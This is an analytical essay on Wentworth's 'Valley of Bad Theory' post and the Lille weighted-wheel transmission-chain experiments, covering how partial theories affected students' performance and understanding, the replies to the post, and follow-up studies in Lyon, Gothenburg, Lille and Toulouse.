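# John Wentworth's "The Valley of Bad Theory" and the wheel experiment behind it

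## The wheel experiment of 2018 and what it found

In *The Valley of Bad Theory* (2018), John Wentworth, who posts on the online forum LessWrong as johnswentworth, claims that people with a partial theory of a system can do worse than people who only use trial and error, while people with a complete theory do best. A partial theory is right about some of what matters but omits the rest or gets it wrong. Wentworth bases this claim on a single experiment, in which French students tried to make a weighted wheel roll down a ramp as fast as possible.

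In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues investigated where good tools come from. They ran the study at the Catholic University of Lille in February and March 2018. A preprint was circulating by late September 2018, when the Darwinian Business blog post *We don’t need to understand how technology works for it to evolve* summarised it. Nature Human Behaviour published the paper on 1 April 2019.

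### Reasoning or accumulation

People in small societies without laboratories or written science made kayaks, dogsleds and powerful bows. One explanation, the cognitive niche hypothesis, is that people are intelligent enough to plan, reason about causes and so invent what they need. The rival cultural niche hypothesis starts from the difficulty of engineering a good bow, which has many interacting dimensions that no single bowyer is likely to have understood. On this view, people copy what works, somebody changes a detail, and the better version survives. After enough rounds, the tool is excellent, although nobody can explain why.

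The two views overlap more than their names suggest. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who took no part in the study, said that people with an imperfect understanding of causes still understand something, and that learners do not tinker at random. But the cultural hypothesis makes a prediction that can be tested in a laboratory. If people pass a device down a line, its performance should improve while their understanding of it stays the same. The team registered that prediction before collecting any data.

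### The chains

They used a transmission chain, in which each participant receives material from the one before and passes material to the next. Each position in the chain represents a generation. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* that such chains are unrealistic, since people outside laboratories learn repeatedly and from many others, but defend them because their simplicity lets an experimenter isolate one variable.

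The Lille wheel had four wooden spokes at right angles, with a weight of about 100 grams on each. Each weight could sit at any of 12 marked positions along its spoke, which gives 20,736 (12⁴) possible configurations. A participant chose a configuration with four sliders on a computer screen, the experimenter set the real weights to match, and a lever released the wheel onto rails inclined at 14 degrees. A program timed the descent over roughly a metre and displayed the average speed.

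The experiment had 140 participants, half of them women, with an average age of about 20. The team randomly assigned them to two treatments of 14 chains each, with five people to a chain. Everyone had five trials. In the first treatment, each person after the first saw only their predecessor's last two configurations and the speeds of those configurations. In the second, they also received a theory, which the predecessor had written by completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…" in fewer than 340 characters. Writers were not allowed to report how fast a particular configuration had gone, so that the theory would not provide a third data point.

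Participants earned money on every trial, up to about three euros for a very fast wheel, plus a share tied to the next person's first two wheels. Under the payment formula, a wheel at 124 metres per hour earned about €1.50 and one at 146 earned about €2.50. A student who tried an unusual design therefore risked earning less, with only five trials to make up the loss.

### Two variables

Two properties of the wheel determine how quickly it gets down the track. The first is its moment of inertia, which measures how strongly it resists changes in its spin. A weight of mass *m* at distance *d* from the axle adds *md*² to the moment of inertia. The innermost mark on each spoke was 6.5 cm from the centre and the outermost about 37 cm, so the same weight added about 33 times as much at the outermost mark as at the innermost.

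For a wheel that balances on its axle, textbook mechanics gives the acceleration down the slope as

*a* = *g* sin *θ* / (1 + *I*/*Mr*²)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *θ* the angle of the track, *I* the moment of inertia, *M* the mass of the whole wheel and *r* the radius of the part that rolls on the rails. The Lille wheel rolled on a thin rubber-covered rod, which makes *r* tiny and the fraction *I*/*Mr*² very large. That is why the wheel crept, taking more than 20 seconds over a metre even at its best, and why bringing the weights inward speeds it up.

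The second property is the position of the centre of mass, the wheel's balance point. With all four weights equally far out it lies on the axle. If the top and right-hand weights move outward it shifts to the upper right, and gravity then helps to turn the wheel in the direction of travel, which gives a quicker start. A shift to the upper left turns the wheel the wrong way, up the rails. (The manuscript calls this second variable the wheel's initial potential energy, and the journal version changed the wording, which is why some quotations from the study have "energy" where others have "centre of mass".)

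The two conflict, because a weight far enough out to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia. Derex and colleagues describe two good compromises. One keeps every weight close to the axle except the top one. The other moves both the top and right weights out. The right weight has more leverage at release, but only half as far to fall. A complete theory of the wheel therefore fits in the space the students had: the weights should be close to the axle, with the top and right ones a little further out than the others. A few students wrote almost exactly that.

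After the five trials, participants took a test of their understanding. They saw ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first, or that there would be no difference. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right, but one answer drawn at random paid five euros if correct. With three options per question, guessing would score about 3.3 out of 10. Later experimenters disputed whether such a test captures what people know about the wheel.

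### Faster wheels, the same understanding

In the chains without written theories, first-generation participants finished on an average of 123.6 metres per hour, which is about 29 seconds for a metre. Fifth-generation participants finished on 145.7, a little under 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel managed about 154, so four handovers had closed roughly seven tenths of the gap. The estimated gain was 5.37 metres per hour per generation, with a 95% interval from 1.58 to 9.02. (The intervals here are Bayesian credible intervals: given the model and the data, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside.)

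Participants' understanding stayed about the same across generations. The average score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, only slightly better than guessing. The estimated change per generation was −0.04, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.25. Even at the top of that range, the last person in a chain would have answered only one more question correctly than the first. A background in physics or engineering made no difference to the scores.

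The wheels improved and the test scores did not, as predicted in the registration. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement required a chain. Some critics of the method think a chain should be compared with one person given the same total number of trials, but no student worked alone through the 25 trials that a chain's five members shared. Derex and colleagues (2024) reply that this comparison is less fair than it looks, because a lone learner gains practice and remembers every attempt, while most attempts in a chain are lost at each handover. On the other hand, a lone learner may lose interest in a long task. This dispute matters less for the question of partial theories, since both Lille treatments used chains of the same length.

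### What happened when students passed on theories

Speeds rose in the theory chains too. For the difference between treatments, the statistical model estimates an overall offset of 3.52 metres per hour (interval −10.76 to 18.13) and a difference in the rate of improvement per generation of −2.23 (interval −7.07 to 2.52). Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the theory chains began slightly ahead and then improved slightly less with each generation. Both intervals contain zero, and the paper accordingly reports that the analyses give no substantial support to the idea that passing on theories affects performance. The University of Exeter's press release, *Complex artefacts don’t prove brilliance of our ancestors*, likewise says that speed rose "at a similar rate".

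This result does not show that theories have no effect on speed. To show that, according to Halsey's (2025) guide for biologists, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a researcher must first decide which differences would be too small to matter, and then check that the whole interval falls inside that range. If an interval merely includes zero, the data are also compatible with every other value in it.

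Derex and colleagues report no such range, and it is hard to think of a reasonable one that would have worked. The chains without theories gained 5.37 metres per hour per generation. At the lower end of the interval, theories would reduce that gain by 7.07, more than cancelling it. At the upper end, they would increase it by 2.52, or nearly half. Because the results are compatible with both effects, the experiment has not shown that the treatments are equal or that one is worse. Fourteen chains per treatment is a small sample for this purpose, and because the members of a chain influence one another, the 70 people in each treatment are far from 70 independent observations. Time and money determined the number of participants.

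On the understanding test, the theory chains gained slightly more per generation than the others, by 0.44 points (interval 0.03 to 0.81). By the fifth generation, participants who had inherited a theory understood the wheel slightly better than those who had not. This is weak evidence, because the interval barely excludes zero, but it counts against the claim that passing on theories made understanding worse in general. The summary by Darwinian Business made that claim, and the manuscript's abstract is easy to read that way because it mentions negative effects on understanding. The data do show negative effects, but only for particular people and particular questions.

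### What a one-variable theory did to its heirs

The team then examined the theories that participants passed along the chains. It had predicted that an inherited theory might restrict what people try, but it chose the analyses that follow after seeing the data, so they were exploratory. Five raters who did not know the research question sorted the theories by whether they contained an accurate statement about moment of inertia, centre of mass, both or neither, and the raters agreed closely.

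Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 6 a full theory, and 18 an irrelevant one. Most of the theories the students handed on were therefore partial or useless, even though the system had only two variables.

Participants who inherited a theory built wheels that fit it. Those with an inertia theory mostly made compact, balanced wheels. Those with a centre-of-mass theory made lopsided ones, with the top and right weights in extreme positions. The six with a full theory made compact, slightly asymmetrical wheels, close to the best design. People in the chains without theories tried a wider range of wheels.

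Test scores followed the same pattern. In the chains without theories, participants did about equally well on both kinds of question. Participants who inherited a theory about inertia did better on inertia and worse on the centre of mass, and the reverse was true for those who inherited a centre-of-mass theory. Participants thus learned something true from a one-sided theory, but it hindered them from learning the rest.

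An inherited theory could produce this pattern in two ways. It may direct attention, so that a person overlooks the other variable even when its effect is in plain view. Or it may limit which wheels a person builds, so that someone who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does. To test the second possibility, Derex and colleagues grouped the 70 people who had inherited no theory by the wheels they had built. Those who had tried both sorts scored evenly on the two kinds of question. Those who had built only balanced wheels understood inertia better, and those who had built only unbalanced wheels understood the centre of mass better. The lopsided pattern therefore appears even without an inherited theory when someone has explored only one side of the problem. The researchers conclude that the theories probably had their effect by narrowing exploration.

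That is a plausible account and a fairly good check, but both halves of it are correlations. The students in Lille wrote the theories themselves, so the theories were not randomly assigned. Each note came with its writer's last two wheels, and a student who believed that weights belong near the axle had quite likely just built two compact ones. The next student then inherited both the belief and two examples of it. Among the people without an inherited theory, causation could also run the other way, since someone who already believed in balance would build balanced wheels and then answer the inertia questions well. An experimenter could settle this by writing the theories and handing them out at random.

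The wheel paper cites as a precedent *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, a 2011 study of children and toys by Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues. Eighty-five preschoolers played with a toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a mirror image. Children whom an adult had deliberately taught the squeak tried 4.00 kinds of action on average, against 5.30 to 6.15 in three other groups, and found an average of 0.72 of the remaining three functions, against 1.15 to 1.3. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children sensibly inferred that a teacher who knew the toy would have shown them any other functions. The parallel with the wheel is looser than it seems, because one of the comparison groups saw an adult come upon the squeak apparently by accident, and those children went on to explore broadly. A fellow student who writes a note after five tries at a wheel is more like that adult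 than like a knowledgeable teacher. If the Lille students narrowed their search anyway, something else was probably the cause, and an obvious candidate is that they had only five trials, all of them for money.

### Neutral here, perhaps harmful elsewhere

The authors call the narrowing effect neutral for the wheels' performance in this experiment, because with two variables, knowing more about one and less about the other roughly cancels out. They conjecture that a partial theory would hurt performance in a problem with many variables, where better understanding of one is unlikely to make up for worse understanding of all the others. The reasoning is intuitive, but the experiment had no many-variable condition, so its data don't directly test the conjecture.

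Derex went further in public. In Arizona State University's press release *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019), he says that incomplete theories "prevented participants from discovering more efficient solutions." If that were true on balance, the theory chains should have ended up with measurably slower wheels, and the comparison of speeds does not establish that they did. He gave Scientific American a more careful version, as an idea for future experiments, in which people with a partly correct theory improve at first and then "get stuck". People who plateau like this stop short of the best wheel but may still be ahead of people with no theory, whereas Wentworth's valley requires that they fall behind.

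### What the two treatments compared

The design varied whether students passed on theories. The 70 people in the chains that did not pass them on were still free to form their own ideas about the wheel, and there are signs that they did. They scored above chance on the test, and their wheels tended to have the centre of mass on the axle or in the upper-right quadrant, where it helps. The paper also says that participants had suitable intuitions and did not explore at random. (*It is not necessary to understand a technology in order to improve it!*, a press release from the French national research organisation CNRS, describes the configurations as "more or less random", which does not fit the paper.) The comparison is therefore between students with their own hunches and students who also had a sentence or two from the person before.

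Testing the valley of bad theory would require a group that really worked without a theory, a group with a partial theory and a group with a complete theory. The Lille experiment had no group without a theory, and its only participants with a complete theory were six people who happened to inherit a good note.

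## Wentworth's post and the replies to it

Wentworth's post takes about two minutes to read. It describes the wheel, draws two lessons from it, and then argues against the conclusion they seem to support. It does not mention AI. The title echoes "valley of bad rationality", an older LessWrong phrase for a period when someone who has begun to study rationality seems worse off than before.

### The argument

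Wentworth reports that wheel speeds rose from person to person, while participants got no better at predicting how fast other wheels would go. He concludes that trial and error, which he calls iterative optimization, doesn't produce understanding even when it works. He also reports that groups that passed on only data performed better than groups that also passed on theories. From this he concludes that passing on theories can make both understanding and performance worse.

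Wentworth writes that people should "not necessarily" optimize and forget about theorizing, because the wheel is a simple system. Anyone who has studied mechanics at university could work out how it moves if they took no shortcuts and checked their approximations, though the work would be tedious. They could then predict the speed of a wheel nobody had built and say for certain whether a better one was possible. They would not get stuck in a local optimum, a design that beats everything similar to it but not the best design elsewhere. If somebody altered the system, they could calculate the effect in advance, while a person who had only tinkered might have to start again.

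Most of the students didn't do this, and passed on improvised theories that left out important factors. Wentworth therefore pictures a valley between people with no theory, who do reasonably well as long as the problem stays the same, and people who do all the mathematics and go straight to the best design. Those in the valley are "really bad at physics and/or math and/or theorizing", and he thinks they should drop their theories and stick with "dumb iterative optimization".

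Wentworth's evidence that a partial theory does worse than none is his report about the data-only groups. He supports the claim that a complete theory does better only with the reasoning about mechanics.

### What the paper had reported

The report about the data-only groups is wrong. In the manuscript that Wentworth quotes, Derex and colleagues wrote that speed increased "at a similar rate" with and without theories. Darwinian Business had reported this correctly in September.

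Wentworth asks in the post why the data-only groups did better, and presents two passages from the manuscript as the authors' answer. One describes the lopsided test scores of students who inherited a one-variable theory, and the other suggests that narrow exploration explains those scores. Neither passage is about speed. Later in the same paragraph, the manuscript calls the effect "performance-neutral".

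In the post's highest-rated comment, Ben Pace pointed out the error. Pace liked the advice to spread observations rather than theories, but quoted the lesson about understanding and performance and replied, "This wasn't found", with screenshots of the paper's text and graph. Pace was right about what the paper reported, but overstated the result by calling the two groups "equally good", since the estimates are compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction.

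A later commenter, Sunny from QAD, suggested that the mistake came from the web page Wentworth linked to, which quoted the paragraph about skewed understanding. On its own, that paragraph sounds as if theories did harm. Thingfinder's *Technology improved, understanding did not* (2018) fits this description. It appeared on the same day as Wentworth's post and reproduces a piece by the economist Alex Tabarrok from the blog Marginal Revolution. Tabarrok says that theories did not speed up the wheel's improvement and that in some respects they reduced learning. A hurried reader could easily conclude that theories had slowed the improvement, although the long quotation underneath includes the sentence about neutral performance. Sunny also slightly misstates the result, saying that people with a wrong theory did worse on the test. People with a one-sided theory did worse on one kind of question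 and better on the other.

Wentworth replied to one comment in the thread, but not to Pace's. In October 2025 the post still contained the claim about the data-only groups, without a correction. Eli Tyre, a reader who spent most of the time developing and revising incomplete theories, thanked Wentworth for the post and said that it had mostly raised the question of whether to live "drastically differently".

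The lesson that trial and error doesn't bring understanding holds up, since it is the paper's main result. The lesson about passing on theories holds up only in part. Participants who inherited a one-variable theory built a narrower range of wheels and had a skewed understanding of them, but nobody observed a drop in performance. The Lille experiment therefore doesn't support the near side of the valley, where a partial theory does worse than none.

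### Doing the mathematics

Wentworth's claim about complete theories is easier to check, because anyone can do the calculation he describes.

The marks on each spoke are 2.8 cm apart, starting 6.5 cm from the axle. Four 100-gram weights at the innermost mark, position 1, add 4 × 0.1 × 0.065², or about 0.0017 kg m², to the moment of inertia. At the outermost mark, 37.3 cm from the axle, they add about 0.056 kg m². Someone whose theory covers only inertia would therefore put every weight at position 1.

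The best wheel has its weights at different positions. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex used a computer simulation of the Lille wheel in which the best configuration was top 5, right 3, bottom 1, left 1. This puts the top weight 17.7 cm from the axle and the right one 12.1 cm from it.

In this configuration the weights contribute about 0.0054 kg m² to the wheel's moment of inertia, more than three times as much as in the compact wheel. The total rises by a much smaller proportion, because the spokes have inertia too. They were wooden poles 28 mm thick and 41 cm long. If the wood had a density of about 500 kg per cubic metre, the four spokes contributed roughly 0.028 kg m². On that estimate the total rises from 0.030 to 0.034 kg m², or by about an eighth. The time a wheel needs for the descent grows with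 the square root of its inertia, so the extra inertia alone would make it about 6% slower.

In return the wheel gets a faster start. Leaving out friction and the small amount of energy in the wheel's forward movement, its energy of rotation after turning through an angle *φ* is

½*Iω*² ≈ *Mgrφ* sin *θ* + *mg*[(*T* − *B*)(1 − cos *φ*) + (*R* − *L*) sin *φ*]

Here *ω* is the speed of rotation, *m* is the mass of one weight, and *T*, *R*, *B* and *L* are the distances of the top, right, bottom and left weights from the axle. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for acceleration. The part before the plus sign is the energy the wheel gains by moving down the slope, and the part after it is the energy the weights release as they fall around the axle. In a balanced wheel *T* equals *B* and *R* equals *L*, so the weights release no energy, and someone who has only thought about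 balanced wheels has no reason to suspect that the second part exists.

For the best simulated wheel, the weights release about 0.22 joules in the first half turn. If the wheel had a mass of two to three kilograms and the rod was about 12 mm thick with its rubber cover, half a turn takes the wheel less than 2 cm down the track, and the slope supplies only about 0.1 joules. The raised top weight thus roughly triples the available energy when the wheel is slowest. The top weight starts directly above the axle, where it can't turn the wheel, so it helps to have the right weight a little further out as well. During the second half of the turn, the weights have to climb again and take the energy back. The raised weight therefore mostly helps the wheel get started, and moving the weights much further out would not be worth the extra inertia.

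So Wentworth is right that the mathematics is manageable and that it works better than a one-variable theory. Turning the equation into descent times takes more work, but a computer can do that for all 20,736 configurations and pick the fastest. The job may be harder than Wentworth's word "anyone" suggests, though. Saral and colleagues thank Antoine Jacquet for providing the equations of motion, although Derex had by then been working with the wheel for years.

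The same numbers give reason to doubt the valley for this wheel. Moving all four weights from the outermost mark to the innermost cuts the total inertia from about 0.084 to 0.030, and the descent time by around 40%. A student whose theory covered only inertia could do that on the first trial, and would probably reach a good wheel, though not the best, sooner than someone with no theory. A centre-of-mass theory is riskier. With the top and right weights at the outermost mark and the others at the innermost, the total inertia is nearly double that of the compact wheel, which on its own would lengthen the descent by more than a third. Whether a partial theory hurts may depend a good deal on which part of the truth it contains.

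People who know enough physics to do the calculation may not do it. In the experiment by Derex and colleagues, a background in physics or engineering did not improve students' test scores. This doesn't refute Wentworth, because a session lasted only about 20 minutes and the test required no calculation, but it suggests that a physics education is little help to people who rely on intuition. Wentworth more or less agrees. He writes in the comments that he would bet that many "physics-savvy" people would start from the idea that only the moment of inertia matters. That theory is incomplete, although such people have the training to work out a complete one.

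### Would you know that your theory was partial?

In a comment on Wentworth's post, John Maxwell argues that someone who has taken a mechanics class has received a good theory that somebody else invented. Inventing one is a different skill, which depends on noticing observations that the existing theory can't explain. Maxwell quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on "theory-induced blindness". Once people have accepted a theory and used it as a tool, they find its flaws very hard to see, and they assume that any observation that doesn't seem to fit has a good explanation they are missing. Kahneman was writing about scholars, so if Maxwell is right, people who are good at theorizing can also be in the valley, and they may believe they are already past it.

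Wentworth answered this comment. He agreed, and said he had thought of adding a few paragraphs on the subject but couldn't find the right wording. He wrote that someone building a theory from nothing should look for people who have already tried many things, and should pay close attention to where their results don't fit. His example was Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics for studying how people in practice solve commons problems, such as the overuse of a shared pasture. He added that people have to calculate what their theory predicts, because otherwise they won't notice when it fails. Someone who tried a few random wheels and calculated the speed of each would soon see that speed did not depend on inertia alone.

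Wentworth's advice would work very well on the wheel. An inertia-only theory implies that every wheel will roll down the track. In the simulation by Saral and colleagues, only 32% of unbalanced configurations did, and fewer than one in a hundred of all configurations are balanced. A person choosing at random would see about two wheels in three fail to descend, which is hard to explain away. But the participants in Lille who inherited an inertia theory mostly didn't build random wheels, and the payment scheme gave them good reason not to. Wentworth's remedy requires people to use some trials on designs that are bad according to their own theory.

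ChristianKl concluded that scientists should publish data in a form that people who haven't learned a field's theory can use. Another commenter, quanticle, pointed out that the physics laboratory CERN already publishes raw collision data along with the software for analysing it. ChristianKl thought lay people would make more progress in biology or psychology than in physics.

Bucky described an engineering team that spent months on a problem with a motor that should have been fine according to the team's calculations. Somebody had entered a wrong input in one calculation, and the test was far too harsh. The test engineers, who had done a great deal of trial and error, had been saying all along that it seemed so. The anecdote doesn't quite fit the valley, since Bucky doesn't say that the team's theory left anything out, but it does show that a correct theory with a wrong number in it can mislead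 people as badly as a partial one. Wentworth's instruction to double-check everything covers the case in principle, but the team presumably thought its numbers were right.

### Was the problem too hard for the students?

The commenter sirjackholland argued instead that people who have never studied physics won't invent mechanics in a few hours, so any theory they come up with will be terrible. The result might therefore be weak evidence about amateur theorizing in general. Sirjackholland thought a better test would use a problem that a group could realistically solve in the time available. Wentworth did not respond.

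The objection is strong against the mathematical theory Wentworth had in mind, since no student was going to derive an equation of motion between trials. It is weaker against theories in words, since a few students wrote down a nearly complete one. Sirjackholland also asks whether blind optimizers would "still" beat theorizers on an easier problem, which assumes a result that Pace had shown was missing from the paper.

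In a separate comment, renato guessed that the researchers wanted to imitate a problem that has no established theory. The paper gives a similar reason. Derex and colleagues chose the wheel partly because it is unfamiliar and because earlier studies had found that Western students understand the motion of wheels poorly. Renato expected people who only optimize to reach a good result faster, but not the best one. Theorizers who worked on many different problems might find a method that solves them all, if they were willing to abandon theories they had invented or inherited. On this view, the experiment was too short to show what theories are good for, because five people with five trials each, all working on the same wheel, had little chance to use a general method.

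### Theories as suggestions

The commenter Unnamed made the most direct case for partial theories, arguing that a theory can open up possibilities as well as close them off. Before anyone has suggested that a variable matters, people may find it hard to explore, either because there are too many things to vary or because they don't recognise it as something they could vary. Once a theory includes the variable, they can try different values and keep what works. Unnamed added the condition that people must be able to use a theory without believing it.

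The wheel illustrates this. It had four sliders, and none of them set the centre of mass directly. To move the balance point to the upper right without adding much inertia, a student has to shift two sliders a little and leave the other two alone. Suppose a student has arrived at the compact wheel and then reads in a note that the top and right weights should be further out. The note is a partial theory, and a student who took it as the whole truth would push those weights to the end of their spokes. A student who treated it as a suggestion could move them one mark at a time, watch the speed, and stop when it began to fall.

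That student is combining a partial theory with trial and error, and it is not obvious where this fits in Wentworth's valley. Wentworth's advice to abandon bad theories assumes that people who have a theory will follow it instead of the measurements. In Lille, many people with a theory seem to have done so, at least when choosing what to build. The format may have encouraged this, since the prescribed opening of every note left little room to express doubt.

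## Later wheel experiments, 2021 to 2026

Researchers in Lyon, Gothenburg, Lille and Toulouse have since run experiments with the wheel, some of them on a computer. Most tested whether a technology can improve while people's understanding of it stays the same. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (2025), by Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, bears most directly on the harm done by partial theories. They randomly gave people one of two partial theories, a complete theory, a misleading theory or no theory. People given one of the partial theories did better than people given none, while those given the other did about as well as people given none, or perhaps slightly worse.

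### The dispute over the understanding test

When the Lille paper came out in April 2019, François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud in Lyon were writing an article with nearly the opposite message, that technological progress depends heavily on people's ability to understand the physical world. A member of their team recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that they soon found it odd that the Lille test let students answer "no difference" instead of picking one of the two wheels, since that answer was always wrong. Students who assumed that each of the three answers was correct equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time.

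If a student answers "no difference" to a third of the ten questions, the highest possible score is about 6.7 instead of 10. Guessing between the two wheels on the remaining questions gives an average of about 3.3, instead of 5 for guessing on all ten. The gap between knowing nothing and knowing everything shrinks by a third. This would hide part of any improvement, but it wouldn't make a steep rise look flat, and the Lille estimate was almost exactly flat.

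The Lyon team built its own wheel, wrote two new 24-item tests, and added a control group that never used the wheel. Each test item had four options, and "no difference" was not one of them. The team collected the data in about a month, starting in February 2020. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reported in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* that understanding rose over the generations along with speed.

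That contradicts the Lille result, but the two experiments differed in more than the test. The Lyon wheel had a steel axle and could reach 230 metres per hour, compared with 154 in Lille, and the Lyon participants earned no money for fast wheels. Any of these differences might have affected what people learned. Speed and understanding both rose, but it is unclear whether people built better wheels because they understood more, or understood more because their predecessors left them better wheels to look at.

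*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Lyon team found that people in the control group, who worked with the wheel without inheriting anything, understood it better than people who had never used it. Trial and error therefore seems to teach people something, which weakens Wentworth's lesson that it brings no understanding even when it works.

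Part of the dispute was over what the Lille researchers had claimed. In his reply to the Lyon group's theoretical article, Derex said they had claimed that a technology can improve without any change in how well individuals understand it, not that reasoning plays no role. That claim is compatible with a role for reasoning if people use the same modest understanding in every generation and the chain preserves what they find.

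In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), the Lyon group asked participants to optimize a physical system after giving them only partial or degraded information. The system still improved, participants understood it better, and their solutions became more alike over the generations. The researchers think people reconstruct missing information by reasoning. However, solutions would also become more alike if people just kept whatever worked better, provided that the best designs resemble one another. The published summary describes no comparison of partial and complete theories, so this study, like the Lyon experiment, provides little evidence about the valley.

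### Better notes in Gothenburg

Högberg and colleagues tested 90 people in 18 chains of five at the University of Gothenburg in the spring of 2022. Six chains followed the Lille procedure for passing on theories. In another six, the experimenter interrupted participants twice to ask about their reasoning. In the remaining six, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Speeds rose in all three groups, and the researchers concluded that the added conditions made no difference.

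In every chain, participants wrote a theory for the next person. The researchers scored each theory from 0 to 4, with up to two points for moment of inertia and two for centre of mass. Scores rose by 0.39 points per generation over the first four generations (interval 0.18 to 0.61), so the fourth person's theory scored on average more than a point higher than the first person's. Scores fell in the fifth generation, probably, the researchers think, because the fifth person knew nobody would read the theory. Higher-scoring theories were associated with faster wheels.

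The Gothenburg results bear on the Lyon objection because the team's understanding test used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille but removed the "no difference" option, which was always wrong. Scores rose only slightly over the generations and were unrelated to wheel speed or the quality of people's notes. So the always-wrong option was not the test's only problem, if it was a serious problem at all.

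Högberg and colleagues conclude more broadly that the test measures a different skill from the one participants practise. Participants build wheels, but are tested on comparing wheels that somebody else designed. A person may have learned to move the top weight out a little and still not know which of two unfamiliar wheels is faster. On this view, the flat scores in Lille show only that students didn't get better at comparing wheels, and they may still have come to understand the wheel they were building.

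The notes are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Everyone after the first person read a predecessor's note before writing one, so people could copy good sentences down the chain. Note quality and speed both rose from one generation to the next, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The researchers' analysis of speed also excluded trials in which the wheel failed to move. That is a reasonable way to study speed, but it would hide some of the damage if a bad theory led people to build wheels that got stuck.

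The study can't show whether passing on theories helps, because all 18 chains did it. Speeds had risen in Lille without any notes, and the Gothenburg chains might have improved faster or more slowly without them. None of the later chain experiments seems to have compared chains that passed on theories with chains that didn't. The Toulouse chains passed on no theories, and the Lyon team mentions no such comparison in its account of its experiment.

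### Handing out theories at random

The 2025 study came closer to testing the valley because it didn't use chains. Derex and colleagues brought 200 people into the Lille laboratory one at a time and assigned 40 to each of five groups. Before seeing the wheel move, everyone chose a configuration and wrote a theory. Four of the groups then read one sentence written by a participant in the earlier experiment. After five paid trials and a bonus wheel that paid three times as much, everyone wrote a theory again.

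One sentence gave an inertia theory, that the weights should be close to the axle. Another gave a centre-of-mass theory, that the top and right weights should be further out than the bottom and left ones. The correct theory was that all the weights should be close to the axle except the top one, which should be a bit further away. The misleading theory was that the horizontal weights should be closer to the axle than the vertical ones.

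Participants were randomly assigned a sentence to read, and it came without any example wheels. This design therefore avoids the main weakness of the original analysis, in which participants received a theory together with its author's wheels. The results for the bonus wheel are below. The differences are apparently in euros, since this wheel paid up to nine euros.

| Theory received | Bonus wheel compared with no theory (95% interval) | Wrote the same theory at the end | Wrote it without having received it |
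|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | +0.93 (0.00 to 1.86) | 63% | 43% |
| Centre of mass | −0.63 (−1.55 to 0.28) | 45% | 18% |
| Correct | +0.92 (0.00 to 1.85) | 45% | 0% |
| Misleading | −0.22 (−1.16 to 0.70) | 30% | 0% |

People who received the inertia theory did better than people who received none, although the lower end of the interval just reaches zero. They were also ahead over all five ordinary trials. For this partial theory, the evidence points away from a valley, as one would expect from the mechanics.

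The centre-of-mass theory is the best candidate for a valley. Its estimated effect on the bonus wheel is negative, and if the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the interval implies about a nine-in-ten chance that the theory did some harm there. But over the five ordinary trials the estimated difference was only −0.01 (interval −0.17 to 0.16). Derex and colleagues describe the group's performance as comparable to that of people without a theory, which is fair, although a modest loss is still quite possible.

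They traced the group's relatively poor results to wheels that didn't complete their first turn. The sentence identified which weights should be further out but not how far, and its readers mostly pushed the top and right weights to the ends of their spokes. The energy equation for the wheel shows why this could stop it before a full turn. With those two weights at the outermost mark and the others at the innermost, the weights release energy at first, but by seven eighths of a turn they have absorbed all of it plus about 0.12 joules more. For a wheel and rod of the size estimated earlier, the slope has supplied a little under 0.2 joules by then, and only the remainder is available to overcome friction. If only the top weight is further out, as the correct theory implies it should be, the weights never absorb more energy than they have released.

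If there was any harm, it came from people taking a true statement too far. Many presumably corrected this by moving the weights back in, since the group improved over its trials about as fast as the others.

The far side of the valley did not appear either, since people with the correct theory did no better than people who knew only about inertia. This is weak evidence against Wentworth because his complete theory is a calculation that predicts the speed of every wheel, while the correct theory here was a sentence containing the words "a bit farther away". Slightly fewer than half of the people who read that sentence built a final wheel that fit it.

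People were also poor at telling a good theory from a bad one before trying it. After reading their sentence, 43% of those given the correct theory and 35% of those given the misleading one changed the wheel they had already chosen, a difference well within the margin of error. Of those given no sentence, 15% changed theirs. Even after five trials with accurate feedback, 30% of those given the misleading theory wrote it down as their own. Their wheels still got faster, though perhaps more slowly than other people's.

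The experiment also refines the idea that theories reduce exploration. People in every group tried nearly the same number of different wheels, about 4.75 in the group without a theory, but the theories changed which wheels they tried. People with the inertia theory built about two balanced wheels for every unbalanced one, while those with the centre-of-mass theory built roughly four unbalanced wheels for every balanced one. The Lille researchers inferred in 2019 that theories steer people towards one part of the problem, and random assignment now makes that inference much more convincing.

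Like the 2018 experiment, the study lacks a group that only used trial and error. Everyone had to write a theory before the first trial, including the 40 people who were given no theory. Of those 40, 4 wrote an inertia theory before the first trial and 17 did after the five trials. None wrote a correct theory. Trial and error had led many of them to a partial theory within about 20 minutes. When a task is this easy to learn from, it may be hard to find people who keep working without a theory, as Wentworth recommends.

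### Sliders without a wheel

Saral and colleagues found a way to get closer to that state. A manuscript of their Toulouse study, in which they thank an editor and two reviewers, was available by March 2026. The study consisted of two online experiments, each with 450 people in 90 chains of five. People passed on configurations and payoffs to the next person in their chain, but no theories.

In a third of the chains, people worked on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. In another third, they had four sliders and no mention of a wheel, but each setting earned the same payoff as the corresponding wheel. In the remaining chains, the researchers assigned payoffs to settings at random, so a good setting gave no clue about any other and people could only try settings and keep what worked.

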